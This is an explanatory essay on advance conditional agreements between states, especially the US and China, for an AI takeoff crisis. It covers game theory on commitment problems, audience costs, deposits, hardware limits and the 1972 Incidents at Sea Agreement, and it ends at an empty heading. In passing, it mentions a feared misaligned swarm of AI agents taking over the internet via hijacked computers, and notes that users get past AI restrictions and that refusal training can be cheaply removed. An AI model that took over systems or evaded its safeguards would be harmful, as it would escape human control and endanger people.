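# Conditional commitments between states, agreed before an AI crisis

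## What agreeing in advance means, and why time might run out

A conditional commitment is a promise to do a stated thing if a stated event occurs. States have long made such promises to one another, most familiarly in defensive alliances, where an attack on one member obliges the others to help. Some researchers now argue that governments, above all those of the United States and China, should make similar promises about artificial intelligence. The governments would agree in advance which developments in AI oblige them to act, what they will then do, and how each will check on the other. Time may be short because companies already use AI to do much of the work of building better AI. If this speeds up progress as much as some forecasters expect, diplomats would have months, perhaps weeks, to negotiate agreements that usually take years.

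### Trigger, response and verification

The trigger is the event or measurement that brings the promise into force. The response is what the parties have promised to do once that happens, such as pausing a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model). Verification is how each side finds out whether the other is keeping its promise. An agreement that may have to work at short notice needs pre-positioned verification, meaning inspectors, records and monitoring equipment that are in place before the trigger.

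In an invented example, two rival states, North and South, sign an agreement in March. The trigger is AI research at any company in either country running at three times its pace before automation for two months in a row. In response, within 72 hours, both governments must halt every training run larger than 10^27 FLOP for ninety days. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a training run's size is the total number it uses. In April each state sends resident inspectors to the other's AI companies and largest data centres, where they can read the research logs and electricity meters.

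For seven months the inspectors report nothing unusual. In November a company in North records a speed of 3.2 for the second month running. North notifies South that afternoon, South's inspectors confirm the figure from the company's logs, and the 72 hours begin. By the third evening the large runs in both countries have stopped, and each side's inspectors can see this on the meters. The two governments now have ninety days to decide what to do about the company's new system. They settled what counts as dangerous, who stops first and whether foreigners may enter a data centre the winter before, so they don't spend any of the ninety days on those questions.

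South stops too, although nothing unusual has happened there. North has to stop just when its own company has pulled ahead, which gives it a reason to cheat. Political scientists call this the commitment problem: both sides would gain from a deal, but both know that one of them will later be able to gain more by breaking it.

### Bans, hotlines, threats and drafts

A permanent ban has no trigger, because the parties stop when it takes effect and do not resume. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, is closer to a ban than to North and South's arrangement, because it treats the risks of advanced AI as possible grounds for slowing or stopping progress for decades. It is a draft that no government has signed, so it binds nobody, but having a text already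 written could save negotiators a good deal of time.

A hotline lets governments tell each other that something has gone wrong, but it does not settle what they do next. The White House has taken steps to set one up with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applauded the move in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. North and South would also want a hotline for the notification in November, but it would not have stopped any training runs.

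Threats are harder to tell apart from conditional commitments, because "if you build it, we will sabotage it" also has a trigger and a response, but the other side has not consented to it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) similarly classifies commitments as unilateral or multilateral, and as conditional or unconditional. It judges unilateral commitments much harder to construct when they are conditional, probably because a party must bind itself to a more complex pattern of behaviour. It also points out that several unilateral conditional commitments can add up to a joint one. If North's law orders a pause whenever South pauses, and South's law orders a pause whenever North does, the two may get a joint pause without a treaty, provided one of them is willing to pause first.

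Years ago, OpenAI made a unilateral, conditional promise of this kind. In its Charter, it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another careful project if that project came close to building advanced AI, for instance if it had better-than-even odds of success within two years. The promise has a trigger and a response but no verification, and OpenAI itself judges whether the trigger has been met.

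### Treaty time and takeoff time

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, took about three years to negotiate. Governments signed it in July 1968, but it did not enter into force until March 1970. Arms treaties are slow for good reasons. Someone has to define and count the weapons, experts on each side have to brief the diplomats, and legislatures have to agree.

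The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days. On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy's national security adviser showed him photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. By noon Kennedy was meeting with about fifteen advisers to choose between bombing the island, invading it, and blockading it while he negotiated. They knew little about what Moscow intended. The two governments did reach a deal, and spy planes could photograph the missiles as they were removed. It is much harder to confirm from outside that a rival has stopped an AI project.

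In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed most nuclear tests, in under two weeks of talks in Moscow. That speed owed a lot to their earlier test-ban negotiations, which had begun in 1958 and failed to produce a treaty.

AI has advanced a great deal in less time than a treaty can take. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models went in four years from struggling to write one sensible line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took longer than that to go from the start of negotiations to entry into force. Most of the four years of AI progress came before what forecasters call takeoff, a period in which progress becomes much faster, mainly because AI does the research.

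The best evidence on whether takeoff has begun comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The doubling is uncertain, since the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration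 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A doubling may be a bigger change than it sounds, as Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better models come partly from bigger computers and partly from better methods, so if methods alone account for the doubling, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times, and perhaps ten times after some months of using up the easy ideas. If the effect keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, within a year.

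The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecast dates because of the METR report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. The term means roughly that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. That they were so badly surprised is some reason both to take the news seriously and to doubt the new dates.

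In September 2026, before METR's report came out, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was playing a growing part in building its successors. He feared that in six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Amodei runs one of the companies driving this acceleration, so he has good information about it but also an interest in how people see it.

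Other forecasters expect slower change. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with them. He suspects that Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain a good part of the speed-up. He also doubts the tenfold gain in labour. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount, which he calculates would mean work goes about 1.3 times as fast. And an AI that excels at AI research may still lack the data to excel at everything else, a possibility METR's evidence does not cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, takes a middle position. He puts the odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and reports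 that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

The case for early agreement depends little on this dispute. A negotiation that opened in December 2026 and moved at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's pace would produce a treaty in force in the second half of 2031, after both Patel's date and Lifland's. Ordinary diplomacy has time only if the sceptics are right by a wide margin. In that case, the drawback of having agreed early is that states may have committed themselves to a trigger that measures the wrong thing.

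### Why short notice makes fear dangerous

Suppose North and South had never signed an agreement. On a Monday, South's intelligence service learns that a laboratory in North may have reached recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human work. South could wait and ask questions, sabotage the laboratory, or put all its resources into speeding up its own AI development.

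In an invented example, South values mutual restraint at 10, acting first at 6, and waiting while North uses its new system against it at 0. If South puts the chance of that last outcome at *p*, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *p*), so South does better by acting first when *p* is above 0.4. South likes mutual restraint best, but attacks out of fear. North can make the same calculation about South. If North learns that South is close to its threshold, North raises its own estimate of the chance of being attacked, which gives South more reason to worry. This is crisis instability: each side gains by acting first, so fear of an attack itself causes one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft lists capabilities that undermine deterrence, and so reward a first strike, among the risks of advanced AI.

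Short decision time makes this worse because South needs time to gather evidence that would lower *p*. In two months, South could send an envoy, watch the laboratory and see that nothing terrible had happened, but with only three days it has to act on what it already believes. If South also thinks that North will be out of reach by the following week, it will lose the option of acting at all if it waits. With an agreement already in force, resident inspectors lower *p* before the crisis, and a pause with a known starting hour reduces what South loses by waiting.

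The incentive to act first also depends on how much the loser loses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals deciding when to deploy human-level AI that might be misaligned. When the winner takes everything, each deploys early for fear of coming second. The larger the second mover's share, the more valuable the prize must be to justify rushing. At an equal split, no prize is valuable enough, and the date of deployment depends on the risk that the AI is misaligned. This result assumes that the winner hands over the loser's half.

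### Fair terms while the winner is unknown

Sharing is easiest to agree on before anyone knows who will have to give. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this argument under the heading "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's name for choosing rules without knowing one's own place under them. The United States and China could each promise that, if it wins the race to superintelligence, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both should want this, because a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of the whole. The expected share is the same, but the first fifth presumably covers a state's survival and independence, which matter far more than what the last fifth would add. Once one side has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share.

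*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion using a model in which a frontrunner and a laggard each choose between racing and pausing. If both are confident that superintelligence is possible and neither considers catastrophe bad enough to deter it, the laggard becomes desperate, the frontrunner becomes confident of winning, and they race. Moderate uncertainty makes a mutual pause stable in more cases, because neither knows whether racing can succeed at all.

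Both governments already have some idea which of them is ahead. American companies lead Chinese ones by some months, so the United States has less reason than it once had to accept the terms it would want as the weaker party. How much less depends on whether a lead of months is enough to decide who wins, which nobody knows yet. Forecasting evidence like METR's might persuade governments to hurry, but it also removes some of the doubt that makes a fair bargain attractive to both.

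### How the idea reached AI policy

Writers on AI governance call the choice states face the "rival AI deployment problem". An actor sees convincing evidence that a rival has a more than 75% chance of being able to deploy advanced AI within two years. It can acquiesce, which avoids a fight but leaves the rival to decide alone how safe the system is and what it is for. It can threaten sanctions, sabotage or military strikes, any of which may escalate further than anyone intended. Or the two can reach an agreement before deployment that forbids deploying the system until the developer can prove it is aligned, and that settles what the rival may use it for. The only argument for the agreement was that it looked like the least bad option, and this left open whether either side could believe the other's promise.

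In that version, the parties still negotiate after the alarming evidence arrives. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes bargaining earlier, through a treaty that sets a compute threshold, a number of training FLOP above which developers face audits. The treaty would also give an international network of AI safety institutes the power to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. Amodei has moved only partly toward this position. The last of the three steps in his September essay is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, as far as possible, but in November he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable and argued for slowing down instead.

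The most explicit proposal about timing comes from the philosopher William MacAskill (2026). In *Idea*, he suggests that the United States commit now to pause frontier development for one month when AI crosses a defined, verifiable threshold, and use the month to hold an international convention. The threshold should come late enough that politicians can see an intelligence explosion approaching and AI can help with the deliberations. It should also come before AI poses a serious risk of takeover, and while other countries can still put pressure on the leading country, for instance by refusing to supply essential equipment.

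## Why an early promise may fail once one side pulls ahead

South can foresee in March that North will be tempted to keep training in November. If South concludes that North won't stop, it has a reason to act while the two are still level, so the promise can fail long before North would break it. Political scientists have studied the same problem in wars between rising and declining powers, and a simple numerical example shows how it works.

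### When the declining side would rather fight now

War is destructive, so some way of dividing what is in dispute will almost always leave both sides better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states sometimes fail to agree on such a division. They may be bluffing about their strength. But war can also break out between states that know everything about each other, because neither can bind itself to a deal and no court or police force will enforce one.

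Suppose two states, A and B, have to divide a prize worth 100. If they go to war, the winner takes the whole prize, but each side loses 10 from the fighting. Today each has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each. An equal split gives each 50, so both prefer it to war.

Next year, however, A's chance of winning will rise to 0.9, and both sides know it. Fighting will then be worth 80 to A, so A will leave B at most 20. A can promise B a larger share now, but next year it will do better by breaking the promise. B can get 40 by fighting today or at best 20 by waiting, so it fights. A also ends up with 40, although it would gladly have settled for 55 if it could have bound itself to take no more.

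The same comparison gives a general rule. Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for A's chance of winning before and after the shift, and *c* for each side's cost of war. Fighting now is worth 100(1 − *p*₁) − *c* to B, while waiting is worth at most 100 − (100*p*₂ − *c*). Fighting now is better when

100(*p*₂ − *p*₁) > 2*c*.

Trouble starts, in other words, when the expected shift in power (here 40) is larger than the combined cost of war (here 20).

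*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) derives a version of this rule for disputes that run over many periods. Bargaining breaks down when the shift within one period exceeds the surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side gets what it could have won by fighting. In the example, the surplus is 100 − 40 − 40 = 20. The rule applies to each period separately, so the speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If A's odds took thirty years to climb from 0.5 to 0.9, the shift might never exceed the surplus in any year, but in a takeoff the whole climb could happen in months.

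Neither side is especially wicked or mistaken. B attacks because, as Fearon puts it, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once A is stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. That peace could be much worse for B than 20. After the shift, fighting is worth 10 − 10 = 0 to B, so A could demand the entire prize and B would gain nothing by refusing.

In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, partly because a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with Austria-Hungary's. Russia might have liked to promise that it would hold back, but in Fearon's view the promise was so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. Fear of a stronger Russia made German leaders more willing to risk war, though Fearon does not claim that it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia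 would give way.

Better intelligence would not necessarily help. Powell points to Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight Hitler as it grew more certain of what he wanted. Resident inspectors could calm a South that wrongly suspects a breakthrough in North, but if the breakthrough is real, they will only confirm that the shift is coming. Repeated dealings may not help either. Ordinarily a state that cheats has to fear retaliation in the next round, but Fearon compares states in the worst case to two gunslingers, either of whom can shoot the other in the back and leave him unable to retaliate.

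Only one side can be first to superintelligence, but Powell shows that a prize can be indivisible without ruling out a deal. If A and B each have an even chance of winning a war, they could toss a coin for the prize and save the 20 they would lose by fighting. The obstacle is that the loser of the toss can still fight.

### How large a penalty must be

Now suppose A promises to leave B 40 next year, as much as B could get by fighting today, and faces a penalty *K* if it breaks the promise. A gets 60 if it keeps the promise and 80 − *K* if it goes to war instead. If *K* is at least 20, A has no reason to break the promise and B has no reason to attack.

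The penalty *K* has to grow with A's advantage. If AI raised A's chance of winning to 0.99 and cut its cost of war to 1, fighting would be worth 98 to A, and *K* would have to be at least 38.

| A's chance of winning | A's cost of war | What fighting is worth to A | Smallest *K* that protects B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 98 | 38 |
| 0.99 | 39 | 60 | 0 |

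In the last row, B has nuclear weapons. A is almost certain to win, but retaliation would hurt it so much that it gains nothing by fighting, so B needs no further protection. This could change if AI could disarm a nuclear power or shield a country against its missiles, but it is far from clear whether AI could do either. The table also assumes that A must fight to break the deal. If A could scare B into handing over the whole prize, breaking the promise at odds of 0.9 would be worth 100 − *K*, and *K* would have to be 40.

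A penalty that looks large when it is agreed may not hurt a state that has since become dominant. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the power shift problem. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a great lead in AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". Other states normally punish a promise-breaker by refusing to trade with it or join its alliances, but a country with a decisive lead may no longer need either. Fines also hurt a richer state less. If AI made a state's economy ten times as large, the same fine might hurt it only a tenth as much.

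So in the example, the penalty needed to hold A to its promise nearly doubles, from 20 to 38, while the penalty others can impose is probably shrinking. Some penalty would remain. Patell and Guest think even a dominant America would lose something by ruling as a hated hegemon instead of outgrowing everyone else in peace. A's lead may also be temporary, in which case A has to consider how the others will treat it once they catch up, and the promise only has to hold until then. But Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone would be enough, and I see nothing in the arithmetic to suggest otherwise.

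### What voters do to a leader who breaks a promise

Leaders can raise *K* by promising in public, if their own voters will punish them for breaking the promise. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) used survey experiments to provide the first direct evidence of it. Respondents read about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version the American president threatens to send troops and then doesn't, and in another the president stays out from the start. Approval of the president was 16 percentage points lower in the first version. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), which built on this experiment, reports that 72% of Tomz's respondents explained their disapproval by the president's saying one thing and doing another.

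A promise to pause AI training is a promise to hold back, so a leader breaks it by acting. Levy and colleagues tested the nearest military equivalent on 2,226 Americans in 2014. When the president threatened to use force and did so, 53% approved. When the president promised to stay out and then used force, 41% approved. Breaking the promise therefore lowered approval by 12 points, while failing to carry out a threat lowered it by 22 points in the same study.

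Even the 12-point loss was easy to avoid. In another version of the experiment, the president cited new information that intervening was in the national interest and added that military experts agreed. The loss fell to 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A government that wanted to escape an AI pause would always have new information to cite, because the trigger is itself alarming news. The loss may not exist at all. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment, run in the summer of 2021, in which respondents were no less supportive of a president who broke a promise to stay out.

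Other experiments suggest that people forgive a broken promise when they like the reason for it. *Is There a Trump Effect?* found that Republicans and Democrats punished President Trump equally for backing down from a threat, but that both Trump and Obama could reduce the damage by calling the retreat "in America's interest". Chaudoin (2012) asked Americans about a leader who breaks a trade agreement. People with no opinion on free trade reacted to the breach, but those who already supported or opposed free trade hardly did. Voters who want their country to win an AI race might well forgive a president who breaks a commitment to win it.

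Surveys can also make broken promises look more important than they are, since respondents have just read about one and have little else to judge the president on. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders avoided threats that would have tied them down. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched an earlier speech, and they cared about national honour even when nobody had made an explicit threat. Authoritarian opponents didn't perceive audience costs in the way the theory requires.

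A partial reply is that leaders who expect voters to punish a bluff will rarely bluff, so historians will rarely see the punishment. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs but think they do so mainly because bluffing is bad policy. Their cases also concern threats. A promise of restraint could work differently, though the surveys give little reason to expect it to work better.

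Their list of excuses is more useful for anyone drafting an AI agreement. A leader who wants to escape a commitment can argue that it didn't cover this kind of event, that some small step already fulfilled it, or that the real response will come later. A trigger worded as "AI research has become dangerously fast" would leave room for all three excuses. North and South's numerical trigger leaves less room, although North could still dispute how its company measured the speed of its research.

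A breach might also damage a state's reputation abroad. In a survey experiment about imagined military build-ups by China and Japan, *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (2024) found that breaking a commitment to peace damages a state's credibility. But the rival has to believe in advance that a breach would do real damage. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* (2026) points out that anger at home sends no signal if people in the other country don't recognise it. Washington would also have to guess how much a broken promise could hurt Chinese leaders among party elites, because they don't face a national electorate.

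### Payments, deposits and shared control

If B doubts what A, the rising side, will do later, A can make concessions to B now. Powell's rule takes account of this, but before the shift A can hand over at most everything there is to divide at the time. How far that compensates B depends on how long A's later advantage will last.

A payment in advance can make up for a short disadvantage, but not for one that a state expects to last for good. Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 100 a year. A single war would cost each side 10 and settle who receives the prize from then on. A's odds of winning rise from 0.5 to 0.9 after the first year. If the prize lasts two years, fighting at once is worth 90 to B. A can offer B the whole first year's prize and credibly promise 20 in the second, for a total of 120, so B doesn't attack. If the prize lasts three years, fighting at once is worth 140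 to B. A can offer 100 now and credibly promise 30 over the following two years, for a total of only 130, so B attacks.

Fearon suggests another form of compensation, in which the rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers did something similar when one of them gained territory and let its rivals make offsetting gains. With AI, the obvious things for A to give are computer chips or access to the best models, which would let B stay closer to A.

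A might willingly give up the chips' value but still fear the bargaining power they would give B next year. Finland faced a somewhat similar problem in 1939, when Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

A deposit works differently, because A gets it back if it keeps its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place assets with an independent third party and forfeit them if it tramples on a rival's interests. This does not depend on voters' anger. But if A gets the assets back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to attack. If the assets are small enough for a legislature to accept, losing them may matter little to a country that AI has made rich. A dominant A could perhaps also seize them back by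 force, though the holder could make that harder by destroying them at the first sign of an attack.

Their most practical version of a deposit is to keep many American AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. American companies could go on using the chips remotely, so the deposit could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. This would be an odd thing to ask of the American government, because it guards its chips so closely.

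Keeping chips abroad is also a mild form of shared control, since the machines would keep running only if two governments tolerated each other. Under fuller shared control, neither government could use the most advanced systems without the other's consent. In the model this keeps A's odds down, which may be better than a penalty because it doesn't depend on hurting A after A has become strong. If each side would lose 10 from a war, A's odds can rise as far as 0.7 before B does better by attacking, provided A leaves B as much as it credibly can. But shared control works only if A can't take sole control in a crisis. A data centre on A's soil with a joint management board would not be enough, since A's soldiers could seize it.

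### Limits built into the machines

A could also try to make the betrayal technically impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to overpower a rival, or that refuse to use them for that purpose even when the government asks. A rival that was sure the guarantee held would not need to trust American intentions.

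Nobody knows how to limit an AI reliably in this way. Users regularly get AI systems to do things the developers tried to prevent, and whoever holds a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) can cheaply undo much of its training to refuse. The rival would also have to rule out a second, secret system without such limits. An AI restricted to peaceful science could still make discoveries that the armed forces then use without its help. It might also help build a successor without the restriction, so the guarantee would have to pass from each generation to the next. A guarantee that nobody could remove would also be dangerous, because the developers couldn't correct a mistake in it.

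The paper's "active shields" apply the same idea to weapons, which would fire only in response to an attack. A shield has to detect attacks correctly even though both sides have reasons to trick it. Its owner may want to start a war, and the enemy may want to switch off the defence. A limit on where a weapon can operate is easier, because the weapon only has to detect its own position. The shields would also have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, or the United States could attack with its other weapons.

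A narrower limit may be enough for a conditional AI agreement. North and South only need to stop large training runs for ninety days, so chips that can't be used together for such runs during a pause would be enough. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that flexible hardware controls of this kind could take several years to develop, which is a reason to start well before the trigger.

### Letting a state leave without breaking its word

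A state may have good-faith reasons to leave an agreement. The trigger might turn out to measure the wrong thing, or a country outside the treaty might race ahead during the pause. If the treaty offers no lawful way out, the state must either keep an obligation it can't bear or openly break the treaty. A state that foresees this choice may refuse to sign.

Arms treaties often deal with this through a withdrawal clause. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and it must explain those events to the other members and the UN Security Council. North Korea gave notice in March 1993. It suspended its withdrawal that June after talks with the United States, a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, and announced its final departure in January 2003. The notice period gave diplomats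 time to keep North Korea formally in the treaty, but it did not stop the country's nuclear programme.

An easy exit weakens the promise. If state A loses only 5 by leaving lawfully, then its real penalty is 5, whatever the treaty says about breaches. A penalty of 25 would deter A from leaving to gain 20, but A would still leave in an emergency in which it would lose 60 by staying. In December 2001, the United States gave six months' notice that it was withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. It broke no rule and lost little by leaving.

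A three-month notice period gives ample warning in nuclear diplomacy but could be useless in a takeoff, because it is as long as North and South's entire pause. If North could resume training on the day it gave notice, South would learn that it was falling behind but could do little about it. The pause would have to stay in force until the notice period ended, and South would need to be free to prepare its response in the meantime.

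Automatic penalties raise a similar question about who can call them off. Patell and Guest consider machinery that would lock or destroy important American assets, such as military data centres, if the United States struck first. Their nearest precedent is the Iran nuclear deal, under which UN sanctions were to return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An override like that vote lets people stop a penalty triggered by a false alarm, but it also gives a dominant state somebody to bully. Patell and Guest leave open whether to include one. Perhaps the answer depends on the penalty, since a country could do without an override if a mistake meant losing a week of computing, but hardly if it meant losing its defences.

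### The American strategy of restraint

Patell and Guest propose restraint because they think it would make the United States itself safer. A rival that expects America to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning lasting power to get its way on every issue, might start a war to prevent it. The United States can reduce that danger by showing that it would leave the rival alone.

Several of their options need no new technology. American diplomats could repeat the same assurances over years. Such assurances are easy to give and so prove little at first, but repeating them gives rivals a chance to notice if American aims change. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The president could appoint people with a record of caring about sovereignty to senior military posts, and the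 Pentagon could tell Congress more about secret weapons that AI helped to design.

Congress could also insist on being consulted before a first strike, but the requirement would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Covert action is another gap, because the president can sometimes limit what most members of the intelligence committees learn, or delay telling them.

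All of these measures put the obstacles inside the American government, where they are weakest if most politicians come to see an advantage in breaking the promise. Some could also cause alarm, since new rules for AI-designed weapons might suggest that such weapons are coming. The deposits, shields and automatic penalties would bind the United States more tightly, but Patell and Guest think it is very unlikely to accept them today, and they don't claim that it should.

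Their hardest case is a rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. Here they reach the same condition as the model of A and B, that the United States must lose at least as much by breaking its promise as it would gain from dominance. Spending money to show good faith doesn't help, because an aggressive America would spend it too. It has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid a war before it becomes dominant. Once it is dominant, that money is already spent and gives it no reason to hold back.

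America may also change its mind. This is the type shift problem. The president who makes the promise may be sincere, but a successor may not be, and power may change even a sincere president. Suppose a peaceful America has some chance of turning aggressive by the time it is dominant. The rival will hold off from a preventive war only if that chance is no greater than the harm from the war divided by the harm from being trampled. If being trampled would be ten times as bad as the war, the rival can tolerate a 10% chance; if it would be a hundred times as bad, only 1%.

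They conclude that a credible promise would be difficult to make in the hardest case, though perhaps possible with a great deal of policy work and some technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which the rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that America will get one, or that America would use it to dominate others.

An example with invented figures illustrates how much these doubts help. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that America would get it if so, and a 40% chance that America would then abuse it. The combined risk is 12%, just above the 10% the rival can tolerate. If a package of modest measures halves the chance of abuse, the combined risk falls to 6% and the rival can wait.

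Then takeoff begins, and the rival becomes certain that the advantage is possible and that America will have it. The total is now 20%, although America has kept every promise and its intentions look no worse than before. To bring the total back under 10%, America would have to halve the rival's doubts about its intentions again, with much less time. An agreement that relies on reassurance would need stronger measures ready to take effect at the trigger, while both governments still have something to lose by refusing them. Patell and Guest study a promise that the United States makes alone, and leave open whether several countries making a joint commitment could use stronger measures.

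## The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that whenever their warships or military aircraft came close to one another on the high seas, both crews would follow set rules and neither would pretend to attack. This was a modest conditional promise, and it was easy to keep on an ordinary day. Over the next fifty years it was also tested by a Middle Eastern war, two deliberate collisions and a wrecked drone, which provide a good deal of evidence on how such rules hold up under pressure.

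### Games of chicken

During the 1960s the Soviet Union turned a coastal navy into an ocean-going one, and its ships began to meet American ships all over the world. *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* (Chai, 2003) describes how the two sides harassed each other. Ships steered across each other's paths to force the other to turn away. Pilots "buzzed" ships at low altitude. Gunners aimed missile launchers and torpedo tubes at the other side, and sailors shone searchlights into its bridge. Some of this was political signalling, but each navy also wanted to learn how ready the other was and how well it performed.

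In 1967 Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan as it tried to keep them away from an American carrier's flight operations. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012) recounts that in May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes over the carrier USS *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea on its next attempt, killing everyone aboard. A captain has very little time to decide whether a low-flying bomber is bluffing.

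### What the two navies agreed

The United States proposed talks in 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. The delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. During the week of the first round, the two governments announced that President Nixon would visit Moscow the next spring, which gave the negotiators a deadline. Herbert Okun, the deputy head of the American delegation, immediately concluded that there would be a deal, because leaders like to have something to sign at summits. The historian David Winkler describes the negotiations in a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

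The main dispute was over whether the agreement should specify in figures how close ships and aircraft could come, as Soviet negotiators wanted. According to Moss, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2018, the Americans wanted only general rules of conduct, and the Soviets gave way on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question. They never settled it. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* notes that the Americans also insisted on leaving out rules for encounters between submarines. The negotiators could finish quickly partly because they set aside the hardest issues.

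Article II requires commanders to observe the international rules for preventing collisions. Under Article III, ships must keep well clear of each other, stay out of the other side's formations, and not hinder a ship that is launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A surveillance ship may follow its target but must avoid "embarrassing or endangering" it (quoted in Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*). Crews may not simulate attacks on passing ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges. Article IV puts similar limits on pilots and forbids aerobatics over ships.

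Each side also gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of exercises that could endanger others. The navies worked out short signals so that captains without a common language could communicate. "UY2" means "I am preparing to conduct missile exercises", and "ZL3" means that the crew has received a signal but not understood it, according to a 2009 article by the Federation of American Scientists. Complaints about incidents go through the naval attachés in the two capitals instead of the foreign ministries. Delegations from the two navies meet once a year to review the year's incidents.

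The agreement has the three parts of a conditional commitment. The trigger is ships coming close to each other, and the response is careful seamanship. Verification requires no inspectors because each crew can see from its own deck what the other is doing.

The first review took place in Washington in May 1973, after an airline mislaid the Soviet delegation's luggage. The American admiral, J.P. Weinel, told his Soviet counterpart that his people hadn't finished searching it. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that the Soviet admiral spent the rest of the visit telling everyone what an honest man Weinel was. The same meeting produced a protocol that extended the ban on mock attacks to merchant ships, closing a gap the two navies had found in the agreement in its first year.

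### Did incidents fall, and why?

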